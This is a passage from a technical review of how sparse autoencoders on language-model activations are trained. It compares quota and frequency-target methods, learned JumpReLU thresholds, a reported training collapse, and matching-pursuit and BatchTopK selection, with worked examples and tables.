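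Such a selection bias would be easy to add to a TopK SAE, but it could waste places in the top k on latents with negative pre-activations, which would output zero after the ReLU and get no gradient. DeSieno's method avoids this problem because the unit that learns does not have to be the one that responds. AuxK similarly trains dead latents on the reconstruction error without using them in the main reconstruction.

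Another way to spread the work is to give every unit a quota. Makhzani and Frey (2014) call their version lifetime sparsity in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*. In a table of activations with one row per input in a batch and one column per unit, TopK keeps the largest entries in each row, whereas lifetime sparsity keeps the largest few percent in each column. With 100 inputs and a quota of 5%, every unit keeps its five strongest activations and learns from those inputs. Earlier autoencoders pursued the same goal with a penalty on each unit's average activity, which Makhzani and Frey found hard to tune.

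Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder trained all its units even at a quota of 1%. A linear classifier using its features misclassified 1.20% of handwritten digits, compared with 1.35% for their earlier k-sparse autoencoder. But if the quota was too small, the features became too global and no longer split the digits into parts. After training, they removed the quota, so a unit could respond to any number of inputs.

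A fixed quota works badly for rare features. If a feature occurs in one input out of 10,000, most batches of 100 don't contain it, but its unit still has to learn from five inputs in every batch. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* tests a milder rule, MinFire, for BatchTopK SAEs. MinFire reserves a place for each latent's strongest positive activation in the batch, then fills the remaining places as usual. In a batch of 4,096 inputs with an average of 45 active latents each, reserving one place for each of 16,384 latents uses about 9% of the places. MinFire is part of the revised recipes described earlier, which changed several things at once, so its own effect is unclear.

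### The price of equal use

DeSieno argues for equal shares because a code that records only which of N units responded carries the most information, log₂ N bits, when all units respond equally often. Equal use is also the right goal for some applications. *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory* (Sacouto and Wichert, 2023) uses DeSieno's conscience to prepare images for a memory that stores patterns in a grid of on-off connections. This memory holds the most patterns when every unit is active equally often and only about log₂ N of the N units are active at a time. The network's codes worked almost as well as random codes with ideal statistics.

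An SAE, however, has to reconstruct its input, and using latents equally doesn't minimize squared error. Some preference for regions where inputs are sparse lowers the error, although DeSieno, who observes this preference in ordinary competitive learning, treats it as a defect.

To see why, suppose that a region of d-dimensional space contains a share P of the inputs and has n units. Each unit covers a cell with a volume proportional to 1/n and a width proportional to n^(−1/d). The region then adds an amount proportional to P n^(−2/d) to the total squared error. Between regions of equal size, moving a unit from one to the other stops helping when P n^(−2/d − 1) is the same in both. This gives

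n ∝ P^(d/(d+2))

Prototype density should therefore be proportional to the data density raised to the power d/(d+2). This standard result of quantization theory assumes enough units that the data density is nearly constant within each cell.

On a line, the power is 1/3. Suppose we have ten units to divide between two equal halves of an interval, with 80% of the data spread evenly over one half and 20% over the other.

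| Units in the dense half | Units in the sparse half | Squared error, relative to the best split | Information in the code (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.80 | 3.32 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.11 | 3.28 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.19 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.15 | 3.04 |

Equal use requires the split of 8 and 2, since each unit then gets 10% of the inputs. This split produces 1.8 times the error of 6 and 4, but conveys 0.13 bits more information. Even 5 and 5, which ignores the density of the data, has a much lower error than 8 and 2. The sparse half contains only a fifth of the data but causes four fifths of the error with 8 and 2, because its two units cover cells four times as wide as those in the dense half.

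Frequency-sensitive learning can avoid most of this problem with a small change, which is to increase the winner's count by its error on the input instead of by 1. The units then tend toward equal shares of the total error rather than of the inputs. The best split, with 6 units in the dense half and 4 in the sparse half, nearly equalizes these shares, since each unit in the dense half causes about 11% of the error and each unit in the sparse half 9%. With 8 and 2, the figures are 2.5% and 40%.

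The extra error from equal use also shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. For the same 80% and 20% of the data, it is 11% in two dimensions and 0.1% in ten. In 768 dimensions, the power is 0.997, so the best allocation is almost equal use. This doesn't show that equal use is harmless in SAEs, because the theory requires far more units than any SAE has. Just cutting each of 768 dimensions in half produces 2^768 cells.

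The more serious problem with equal use in an SAE is that features differ in how often they occur. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, an equal share means each latent is active on about one token in 1,000. A feature present in 10% of tokens would have to be split among about a hundred latents. A feature present in one token out of 100,000 would fill only a hundredth of its latent's share, so the latent would also have to respond to other things. Equal use would keep every latent alive, but many would be hard to interpret.

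### Different targets for different latents

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), which controls how often latents are active without making them all equally active. It divides the latents into groups of equal size, each with its own target frequency. In the basic description, the highest target is about 0.1 and each group's target is half the one before. A latent active on up to 10% of inputs can then represent a common feature, while one with a much lower target can specialize in a rare one. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* uses a simpler division, in which inhibitory neurons have twice the target rate of excitatory ones.

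The SAE in GBA has tied weights, and the optimizer trains everything except the encoder biases. These start at zero and change only every 50 training steps. For each latent, the program tracks the fraction of recent inputs on which the pre-activation was positive, p̂, and the highest pre-activation, r. It then applies two rules:

- If p̂ is above the group's target, lower the bias by γ₋r, but never below −1.
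- If p̂ is below one in a million, raise the bias by γ₊ times the average r of the live latents in the group, but never above 0.

Subtracting all of r would silence the latent on those inputs, so γ₋ is a small fraction. If γ₋ were 0.1 and the weights didn't change, a peak of 0.5 would fall to 0.45 after one update and to 0.17 after ten, but never reach zero. A silent latent has no positive peak, so the second rule uses the group's average instead.

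Chen and colleagues call the frequencies targets, but the rules treat them as upper limits. A latent in the 10% group that is active on one input in 10,000 breaks neither rule, so its bias doesn't change. DeSieno's conscience mechanism would keep pushing such a unit toward an equal share.

In GBA's main experiments, ten groups of latents had target activation frequencies from 0.1 down to 0.001, each about 0.6 times the one before. If all 66,000 latents had been active exactly as often as their targets allowed, about 1,600 would have been active on an average token. But GBA had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity, and its error was close to that of a TopK SAE with k = 300. This suggests that roughly 300 of its latents were active at a time, far fewer than the targets allowed.

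The limits of −1 and 0 on the bias also matter. Without the lower limit, the first rule would keep lowering the bias of any latent that represents a feature more common than the highest target. With it, a few latents in the experiments were active on more than 10% of inputs. Ignoring the shared bias that the SAE subtracts, each input has length one, so a latent with a bias of −1 can be active only if its weight vector is longer than one. The limit works because the weights can grow during training.

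GBA caps each bias at 0, which limits the dead latents it can revive. It can revive a latent whose bias has been driven too low, but if a large mean in the data makes w·(x − c) negative on every input, the latent stays dead even with a bias of 0. Judging by its formulas, GBA therefore does not remove the need for mean-centering.

The second rule also needs a large sample. A million or more recent inputs are enough to distinguish a useful latent that is active on one token in 100,000 from a latent in Bricken and colleagues' ultralow density cluster, which is active on about one in 10 million. With only 100,000 inputs, the useful latent has a 37% chance of never being active, and GBA would then raise its bias unnecessarily.

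In exchange, GBA avoids the self-reinforcing upward drift of thresholds under an L1 penalty, because it uses no penalty and the optimizer doesn't train the biases. Training thresholds by gradient causes other problems too.

### What the recovery theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method finds every feature in the data. More precisely, for each of n features, at least one latent of its own ends up pointing almost exactly in the feature's direction, after a number of training steps that doesn't grow with n. They describe it as the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. It requires the following:

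- Each input is a sum of at most s features with coefficients of zero or more, where s stays fixed as n grows.
- The feature directions are random, which makes them nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.
- Whenever a feature is present, the chance that any other particular feature is also present is far below 1/√n.
- All features are about equally common, and each is strong in enough of the inputs that contain it.
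- The SAE is extremely wide.

The condition on pairs of features is hard to meet in language. With 65,536 features, 1/√n is 0.4%. A feature for French legal text would violate the condition, because a feature for French would almost always be present with it. The condition also matters outside the proof. In simulations with 256 features, where 1/√n is 6%, the share of features that the SAE recovered dropped sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached that value.

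The required width is even less realistic. When each input has s equally strong features and p is the target frequency, the width is about n(1/p)^s latents. With 384 features, s = 3 and p = 0.01, this is 384 million latents, but 1,024 or fewer were enough in most of the simulations. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to an assumption that simplifies the proof by making the SAE's output vanishingly small, so that no latent affects another. In a real SAE, competition between latents helps training, because once a latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error and other latents are less likely to learn it.

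The simplified method also has only one group, and its bias never changes. Chen and colleagues justify the fixed bias by showing that the pre-activations keep almost the same bell-shaped distribution throughout the short training run, so a fixed bias corresponds to a fixed activation frequency. Still, the theorem covers only a well-chosen constant threshold, not the rules that adjust the bias. It also assumes that all features occur equally often, although the groups are meant to handle differences in frequency.

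The theorem does give a reason to expect different groups to learn different features. For a feature that occurs with frequency f, the target frequency should be above f and below roughly √f. A latent with too low a target can't respond every time the feature is present, while one with too high a target responds to so many other inputs that they obscure the feature. For example, if a latent is active on 10% of inputs, a feature that occurs in one in 10,000 inputs would be present in at most a thousandth of the inputs the latent learns from.

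By this rule, a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens needs a target between 0.0001 and 0.01. Five of the ten groups in the main experiments have targets in that range. The lowest target, 0.001, is suitable for features as rare as about one in a million tokens. These ranges are only a guide, because the upper bound is lower if the features' coefficients vary more, and the derivation treats all features as equally common.

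### Results with and without groups

The most direct test of the groups used synthetic data in which half the features were weaker than the other half. When the weak features were rarer, the single-group method recovered far fewer of them once they occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the strong ones. GBA still recovered a good part of them when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often. When the weak features were equally common but had smaller coefficients, the groups gave no clear advantage, as one would expect, because the groups differ only in how often their latents may be active.

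The groups also helped on a real language model. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At equal sparsity, GBA had a lower reconstruction error than both the single-group version and SAEs with an L1 penalty, and about the same error as TopK.

GBA's settings also needed little tuning. Its error changed little with the number of groups as long as there were at least ten, or with the lowest target as long as the highest was large enough. A highest target of 0.05 was too low and raised the error. Chen and colleagues recommend a highest target between 0.1 and 0.5. The upper limit is 0.5 because a latent with a bias of zero is active on about half of all inputs.

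The evidence on consistency is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained each kind of SAE with three seeds, on one layer and one dataset, and counted how many latents had a close match in both other runs. They looked only at the latents with the highest peak activations, or with peaks that stood out most from their usual activity.

| Latents compared | Approximate number | Most consistent | Least consistent |
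|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.3% by peak activation | 200 | L1 | TopK |
| Top 0.05% by peak activation | 33 | GBA | TopK |
| Top 0.3% by how far the peak stands out | 200 | L1 | TopK |
| Top 0.05% by how far the peak stands out | 33 | L1 | TopK |

GBA was more consistent than TopK throughout, but the older L1 method beat it in three of the four comparisons. The one that GBA won involved about 33 latents out of 66,000. These results support choosing GBA over TopK if reproducibility matters, at least for the most strongly active latents. They don't show whether the other 99.7% of latents are reproducible. They also don't show whether the groups themselves make a difference, because they don't include a comparison between GBA and its single-group version.

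Giving groups of latents different target frequencies answers the main objection to equal use, since common and rare features no longer have to fit the same activation frequency. But choosing the groups still means guessing how many features there are at each frequency. If the groups are the same size and each target is a fixed multiple of the one before, there are as many latents for features that activate around 10% of the time as for those that activate around 0.1%. If feature frequencies follow something like Zipf's law for words, in which the hundredth most common word is a hundredth as frequent as the most common one, there are about a hundred times as many features near 0.1% as near 10%. Most latents should then be in the groups with low targets.

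The targets are only ceilings, so a wrong guess does less harm than it would under a strict quota, and latents with high targets can still learn somewhat rarer features. Chen and colleagues mention that groups could have different sizes, but found equal ones robust enough. Their tests on Qwen measured reconstruction error and sparsity, and an SAE could do well on both while missing most very rare features, because those features contribute little to either measure.

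## What goes wrong when activation thresholds are learned?

Földiák's thresholds and Group Bias Adaptation follow a rule about how often a unit should be active. Many SAEs instead learn each threshold from the training loss, so that a latent is active when it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. This avoids guessing how common the features are. But the loss provides no ordinary gradient for the threshold, and the usual substitute gradient only affects latents whose pre-activations come close to the threshold.

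### Separating detection from size

In a ReLU SAE, raising a latent's threshold also shrinks the activations that still pass it. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 1.0 when its feature is present and up to 0.3 when it is absent. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.3 removes the false activations but also reduces the true ones to 0.7.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder into two paths in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. One path, the gate, determines which latents are active, and the other estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the activations. Because the gate's output is either 0 or 1, the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. They therefore add an auxiliary loss, which measures the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input from the gate's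 positive pre-activations. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to reconstruct the input similarly well.

If the two paths use the same encoder directions, the gate amounts to a threshold at which the activation jumps up from zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train that threshold directly. Their activation function is

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

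With θ at 0.5, the latent in the example ignores the 0.3 and passes on the full 1.0. The loss is

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active latents)

The second term, the L0 penalty, adds the same amount to the loss for every active latent, however large its activation, and so causes no shrinkage. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed better than Gated SAEs at equal sparsity and at least as well as TopK SAEs. The method is still in use, for example on the Qwen3 language models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

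### A gradient that exists only near the threshold

A tiny change in θ usually changes nothing on a given input, because the latent stays on or stays off. The loss on that input therefore has zero gradient with respect to θ. The average loss over all inputs does have one, because some inputs lie right at the edge:

gradient = (average of I at the threshold − λ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, and I = 2θ d·(x − x̂), where d is the decoder column. I measures how much the error grows when the latent turns off, and λ is how much the sparsity penalty falls. If the pre-activation at the threshold equals the amount of d still missing from the reconstruction, turning the latent off increases the error by θ². The threshold then settles at √λ, where the two changes are equal.

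Few inputs in any batch have pre-activations exactly at the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues averaged I − λ over inputs whose pre-activations fell within a band of width ε around it. The estimate is noisy if the band is too narrow to contain many inputs, and biased if the band is wide enough to include inputs that a small change in θ would not affect. They scaled the data to a mean squared length of 1 and set both ε and the starting threshold to 0.001.

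The number of inputs in such a band depends on the threshold. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the pre-activations at the start of training have a standard deviation of about 0.017 if the data are centered and vary equally in all directions. Roughly 98 inputs in a batch of 4,096 would then fall in the band at the starting threshold, but only about one would at a threshold of 0.05.

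### A latent below the band

A small example shows how a threshold can stop updating. A feature has a strength of 0.55 whenever it is present, λ is 0.25, the band is 0.2 wide, and no other latent is active. The feature is worth representing, because leaving it out adds 0.55² ≈ 0.30 to the error and saves only 0.25 in sparsity penalty.

| Pre-activation | Threshold | Band | Latent | Push on the threshold |
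|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Active | Up (0.25) |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.66 | Inactive | Down (0.37) |
| 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.66 | Inactive | None |

In the first row, the latent already reconstructs the feature perfectly, so I is zero and only λ pushes on the threshold. This push is an error caused by the wide band, since no input lies exactly at 0.50. In the second row, the threshold has passed 0.55, so the feature is missing from the reconstruction and the push reverses. If the pre-activations varied slightly around 0.55, the threshold would settle among them and keep the latent off for about 41% of the inputs that contain its feature.

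Now suppose that updates from other inputs shorten the latent's encoder row while the threshold is high, so its pre-activation on the feature drops to 0.42. Turning the latent on would still cut the error from 0.30 to 0.02, a reduction larger than λ. But 0.42 is below the band, so the threshold gets no gradient. The encoder and decoder get none either, because the latent is inactive, and the latent is dead if no other input raises its pre-activation to the band.

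The band also gives latents some protection against dying. Under JumpReLU, only inputs inside the band push a latent's threshold up, whereas under an L1 penalty every input that activates the latent does. The push therefore ends under JumpReLU once the threshold is half the band's width above the latent's highest pre-activation. This may be why Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in their JumpReLU SAEs, even without resampling. In SAEs trained with the original Gated loss, about 40% of latents were dead at one layer despite resampling.

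A more common complaint is that thresholds learn slowly. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by an SAE researcher, reports that with the original recipe, the number of active latents hardly responds to λ until about a billion tokens into training. Part of the delay comes from the recipe's settings. Training adjusts the logarithm of θ, and Adam moves a parameter by at most about one learning rate per step on average. At the published learning rate of 0.00007, a threshold takes at least 56,000 steps, or 230 million tokens, to rise from 0.001 to 0.05. Until the thresholds rise, nearly half of all latents are active on a typical input.

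### The sliding threshold of 1982

An older theory makes the speed of a threshold a condition for stability. Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (1982), in *Theory for the Development of Neuron Selectivity*, wanted to explain how neurons in the visual cortex come to respond to some patterns and not others. Their threshold does not decide whether a neuron responds. It decides whether a response strengthens or weakens the neuron's weights:

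Δw = η v(v − θ)x

Here v = w·x is the neuron's response. Responses above the threshold θ strengthen the weights on the active inputs, while weaker positive responses reduce them. The threshold follows the neuron's average response raised to a power greater than 1, so it rises faster than the response.

Udeigwe, Munro and Ermentrout (2017), in *Emergent Dynamical Properties of the BCM Learning Rule*, study a later version of the rule, in which the threshold θ follows the running average of v². The weights change with time constant τ_w and the threshold with τ_θ, where a larger constant means slower change.

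A neuron that repeatedly receives one input of length one shows why the threshold has to adjust quickly. The neuron is at rest when v and θ are both 1. Suppose a disturbance raises v to 1.1. If θ adjusts at once, it rises to 1.21, which is above v, so the weights shrink until v returns to 1. If θ adjusts slowly, it is still near 1, which is below v, so the weights grow and raise v further. By the time θ catches up, v has overshot, and the correction overshoots in the other direction. Linearizing the two equations gives the stability condition τ_θ < τ_w. For an input of length A, the condition becomes τ_θ < τ_w/A², because stronger inputs make the response grow faster.

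With two equally common inputs of length one, Udeigwe and colleagues find that the neuron can settle on one of them only if

τ_θ/τ_w < 1/(1 − b²)

where b is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. In simulations with inputs 45° apart, the neuron settled at a ratio of 0.25. At 1.7 its responses oscillated, although it still preferred one input, and at 2.5 it lost its preference. The formula puts the limit at 2, so random switching between the inputs probably sustained the oscillation at 1.7. If one input is much stronger than the other, the limit for a neuron that prefers the strong one again shrinks as 1/A². With three inputs and two weights, the responses can even become chaotic.

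Other learning rules can have the same problem. *Models of Metaplasticity*, a review of learning rules for neurons, describes large oscillations in models that scale a neuron's weights to bring its firing rate to a target, if they estimate its actual firing rate too slowly.

### Can SAE thresholds keep up?

JumpReLU thresholds change much more slowly than the weights. At the published learning rate, Adam can move each of the 3,584 weights in an encoder row by 0.00007 in one step. If all these changes increase the pre-activation for the same input, it rises by about 0.003, three times the width of the band. A threshold of 0.05 moves by only 0.0000035, about a thousandth as much. This is a worst case, since a batch contains many inputs that pull the weights in different directions, but a literal version of the 1982 condition would clearly not be met.

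A slow threshold does not make JumpReLU unstable, because an SAE does not rely on its threshold to limit its weights. In the Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro rule, the weights can grow without limit if the threshold is fixed. In an SAE, an activation that is too large increases the reconstruction error, so training pushes it back down. A slow SAE threshold should therefore mainly lead to the wrong number of active latents.

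*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes such a case. Its JumpReLU SAEs add random noise to the pre-activations, and their loss penalizes deviations from a target of 256 active latents. At the two highest noise levels, only 122 and 203 latents were active on average. The paper attributes this to noise pushing pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the loss could lower the thresholds. This failure is much milder than the runaway growth that the 1982 rule has to prevent.

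### A collapse on SmolLM3-3B

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, report a more serious failure. The latents in their autoencoders can be negative as well as positive, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. Each latent has a learned threshold on either side of zero and outputs zero between them. The thresholds stay fixed for the first 80,000 of the 450,000 training steps on the language model SmolLM3-3B.

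Wieciech and colleagues found that reconstruction collapsed in SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on the output of a middle layer. At about 64 active latents, these SAEs did slightly worse on average than a constant prediction, while other SAEs explained at least 99% of the variance. The worst run had a squared error more than five times that of a constant prediction. The collapse occurred with all three seeds, but only at the stronger sparsity penalties. The same design was stable at the other five sites they tested in two models.

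The researchers reviewed the training records of every run at the failing site, including abandoned pilots. In the main set of runs, the error typically began a sustained rise eight steps after the thresholds started to learn. To check the diagnosis, they trained 12 new SAEs with the thresholds fixed for the first 0, 40,000 or 80,000 steps. At the 80,000-step setting, they also tried two strengths of the auxiliary loss. All 12 SAEs collapsed. In those with thresholds fixed for 80,000 steps, the trouble began within four steps of the thresholds starting to learn. Neither a longer wait nor a weaker auxiliary loss prevented the collapse.

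What did separate good runs from bad ones was a detail of resampling. Every 12,500 steps, the program gives dead latents new weights. In some runs it also reset their thresholds to the starting value, while in others the new latent inherited the old threshold. Adding up the published counts gives:

| Latents | Threshold resets | Collapsed | Degraded | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | No | 52 | 0 | 20 |
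| 32,768 (the 12 new runs) | No | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,384 | No | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 32,768 | Yes | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 16,384 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 56 |

These runs also differ in other ways, including their starting thresholds and lengths. The closest comparison is between wide SAEs with a starting threshold of 0.5 and 80,000 fixed steps. Of these, 17 of the 24 trained without resets collapsed, while none of the 8 trained with resets did, although 2 of those 8 got noticeably worse. The records of the 8 runs with resets end at step 200,000, late enough to catch a collapse that begins right after step 80,000.

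The timing is still puzzling. While the thresholds are fixed, resetting them to their starting value changes nothing, and the first resampling after their release comes at step 87,500. A reset then can't prevent a collapse that began 7,500 steps earlier. The reset might end the collapse quickly enough that the run still counts as stable, or the resets might change something besides the thresholds. Wieciech and colleagues leave a full test, which would vary width, starting threshold and resets independently, to future work.

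They note that the failing site has the widest range of activation sizes. This resembles the 1/A² limit, under which strong inputs require a faster threshold. The resemblance is weak evidence, though, because the collapse started when the thresholds began to move, whereas the old theory predicts trouble when they move too slowly. Abrupt switching could also explain the collapse. If the runs used Adam, eight steps at their learning rate of 0.0003 could move a threshold by little more than 0.01. Even such small movements could do damage if they turned many latents on or off at once, because each switch makes the output jump.

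### Where thresholds and biases start

Anthropic's January 2025 notes describe a JumpReLU recipe that starts differently, with about 10,000 latents active on an average input. It uses a sample of the data to set each encoder bias so that the latent is active on a fraction 10,000/m of the inputs, where m is the number of latents. With 131,072 latents, this is 7.6%. A sparsity penalty that rises throughout training then reduces the number of active latents.

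This is a target firing rate, as in Földiák's network, but it applies only at the start. It should prevent the initial deaths that Simon and colleagues trace to a large mean, because each latent's bias offsets its own shift. Mean-centering was not enough for data like Evo1's, and the initialization should help there too, because each latent gets a bias suited to its own signal and doesn't have to outscore the others. These are predictions from the procedure; Anthropic says only that it thinks the initialization is important for avoiding dead latents.

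The recipe also uses a much wider band, with ε = 2 on data whose average length is the square root of the dimension. For Gemma 2 9B, this is about 0.033 on the original recipe's scale, or 33 times the original width. Anthropic's encoder rows start very short, so pre-activations vary little and nearly all of them begin inside the band. Every latent's threshold can therefore learn from almost every input, compared with about 2% of inputs in the original recipe. The substitute gradient trains the encoder as well, whereas in the original it trains only the thresholds.

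Another penalty applies to inactive latents, in proportion to how far they are below their thresholds. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which follows Anthropic's recipe, applies it to the pre-activations of dead latents. The penalty isn't limited to a band around the threshold, so it would reach the stranded latent in the earlier example. Its coefficient is only 0.000003, but a silent latent gets no other gradient, and the size of Adam's updates depends little on the size of the gradient.

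DeSieno's objection to leaky learning also applies here. The penalty pulls a latent's encoder row toward every input that doesn't activate it, so a dead latent drifts toward the mean of the data. If the data are centered, the pulls on the row average out, and mainly the bias and threshold change.

In the post on Anthropic's method, SAEs trained this way responded to the sparsity coefficient much as L1 SAEs do, needed far fewer tokens than with the original recipe, and worked on small synthetic problems where the original had failed. The post compares whole recipes, so it can't show which change matters. *SynthSAEBench* also got few dead latents, but with the original method, setting both the starting threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0, with no gradual increase in the penalty. These settings were tuned for synthetic data, and the paper does not test them one at a time.

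Wieciech and colleagues did vary the starting threshold on its own, on Pythia-1B, another language model:

| Starting threshold | Dead latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.9% | 71.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 74.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 74.3% |
| 1.0 | 7.8% | 74.4% |

Based on this evidence, they recommend values between 0.1 and 1.0. But for the site that collapsed on SmolLM3-3B, they recommend a small starting threshold with resets, and most of the stable runs there started at 0.001. The best starting value seems to depend on the activations, so neither recommendation is a safe default for a new model.

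### Tested remedies and common practice

Few of these choices have support from experiments that change one thing at a time.

| Choice | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the band | Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared several | Little difference |
| Width of the band | Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a range of values | 0.001 worked well across models and layers |
| Starting threshold | Wieciech and colleagues tested five values at one site | 0.1 left the fewest dead latents |
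| Time before thresholds learn | Wieciech and colleagues tested three lengths at the failing site | All runs collapsed |
| Threshold resets | Wieciech and colleagues compared existing runs | No collapses with resets, but other settings also varied |
| Biases set to a firing rate | Anthropic's practice | No separate result |
| Penalty on inactive latents | Anthropic's practice | "Extremely helpful" against dead latents, without figures |

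Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test all its choices extensively. In all the experiments in the table, the thresholds and weights have the same learning rate, although their relative speed determines stability in the Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro rule. Repeating the SmolLM3-3B runs with higher and lower learning rates for the thresholds would show whether relative speed also affects the collapse.

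## What does competing for k places do to the surviving latents?

A TopK SAE has no thresholds to learn, but a latent that wins regularly can still duplicate what another latent already reconstructs or respond to a mixture of features. Counting dead latents won't detect either problem.

### Selection without inhibition

In many classic networks, such as Földiák's, units that often fire together inhibit one another. TopK lacks this inhibition, and a latent's score depends only on its own encoder row and bias, so two nearly parallel latents both score high on the same input and can both take a place.

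Take three atoms of length one:

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.9, 0.436, 0), c = (0, 0, 1)

Let k be 2 and the input be a + 0.5c = (1, 0, 0.5). Suppose the encoder rows equal the atoms and there are no biases.

| Atom | Score on the input | Score after subtracting a |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.9 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 |

TopK selects a and b, although the input contains no b. Using their scores as coefficients gives the reconstruction a + 0.9b = (1.81, 0.39, 0), which has a squared error of about 1.06. Leaving out c accounts for 0.25 of this error, and adding b accounts for the other 0.81.

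Matching pursuit, an older sparse-coding algorithm, repeatedly selects the atom with the highest score, subtracts its contribution from the input, and rescores all the atoms on what remains. Subtracting a lowers every other atom's score by a's coefficient times the overlap between the two atoms, so b's score falls by 0.9 and c's doesn't change. The algorithm therefore selects a and then c here, and the error is zero. In effect, matching pursuit adds the missing inhibition and makes it strongest between the most similar atoms.

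A trained SAE can avoid some of these mistakes because its encoder rows don't have to equal its atoms. With the rows (1, −2.06, 0) for a, (0, 2.29, 0) for b and (0, 0, 1) for c, the scores are 1, 0 and 0.5, and TopK selects the right pair. But this exact solution is possible only when there are no more atoms than dimensions. With 32,768 atoms in 768 dimensions, no encoder row can be orthogonal to all the other atoms, so training can only correct the overlaps that matter most. Lowering b's bias to −0.7 is a cruder fix. It reduces b's score to 0.2, so TopK selects c instead, but when the input is only b, it reduces b's score to 0.3, below a's 0.9.

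### What matching-pursuit SAEs show

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built SAEs that use matching pursuit as the encoder. They measured how much the atoms overlap, both across the whole dictionary and among the atoms active on the same input. Standard SAEs often selected overlapping atoms together, as in the example above. The atoms that matching-pursuit SAEs selected together overlapped less, even though their dictionaries had more overlap overall. Matching-pursuit SAEs also explained more of the variance at equal sparsity on all four vision models in the study.

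Better reconstruction did not lead to more useful latents on a language model. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025), matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations of Google's Gemma-2-2b better than standard SAEs did at equal sparsity, but classifiers that used only one or sixteen of their latents were less accurate. Training took about a day instead of two hours, because each selection takes as much computation as a full pass through a standard encoder.

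*SynthSAEBench* suggests why the better reconstruction may not help. Its synthetic inputs combine 16,384 known features. The researchers made these features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions. Matching-pursuit SAEs then reconstructed the inputs better, while the other SAEs reconstructed them less well. But the matching-pursuit SAEs' latents matched the true features less closely, because these SAEs had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

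Neither study found any dead latents in matching-pursuit SAEs, even without an auxiliary loss. Inhibition may be the reason, because once the first winners have reconstructed part of an input, including any large mean, that part no longer affects the remaining selections, so an early lead does less to shut out other latents. This explanation is an inference. Chanin cautions that much wider SAEs might still have dead latents.

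### Pooling the places over a batch

TopK also gives every input the same number of places, however much the input contains. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, point out that this suits data in which every concept has the same number of dimensions. But some concepts need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent as a circle.

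*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a method that pools the k places per input across a batch. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. With an average of 32 active latents, it reconstructed activations from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. Some inputs had a single active latent and others more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few were the token that marks the start of each text, which carries little information. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the pooling, so the code for an input no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

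*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the change in terms of penalties. TopK in effect charges a different price for an active latent on each input, while BatchTopK charges one price throughout the batch. The consequences for rare latents are easy to see with two inputs and k = 2:

| Input | Activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | Common 6, common 5, rare 4 | 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 |
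| Quiet | Common 3, rare 1 | 3, 1 | 3 |

BatchTopK helps a rare latent that responds strongly on inputs with many strong activations, but hurts one that responds weakly on inputs with few. Bussmann and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but it follows from the selection rule. Favoring strong activations makes sense for reconstruction, since a latent with activation y can remove about y² from the squared error. But a latent whose activations never reach the common threshold will die, even if it reliably detects its feature. JumpReLU avoids this by giving each latent its own threshold.

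*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsemax, another way to vary the number of active latents. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from all the scores of an input and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the results add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.2 give two active latents, while 3, 1.5 and 0.2 give only one. On GPT-2 activations, this SAE had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at all four dictionary sizes. But TopK's error jumped between 0.010 and 0.059 as the dictionary grew, so the comparison may not be reliable.

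### Splitting, absorption and hedging

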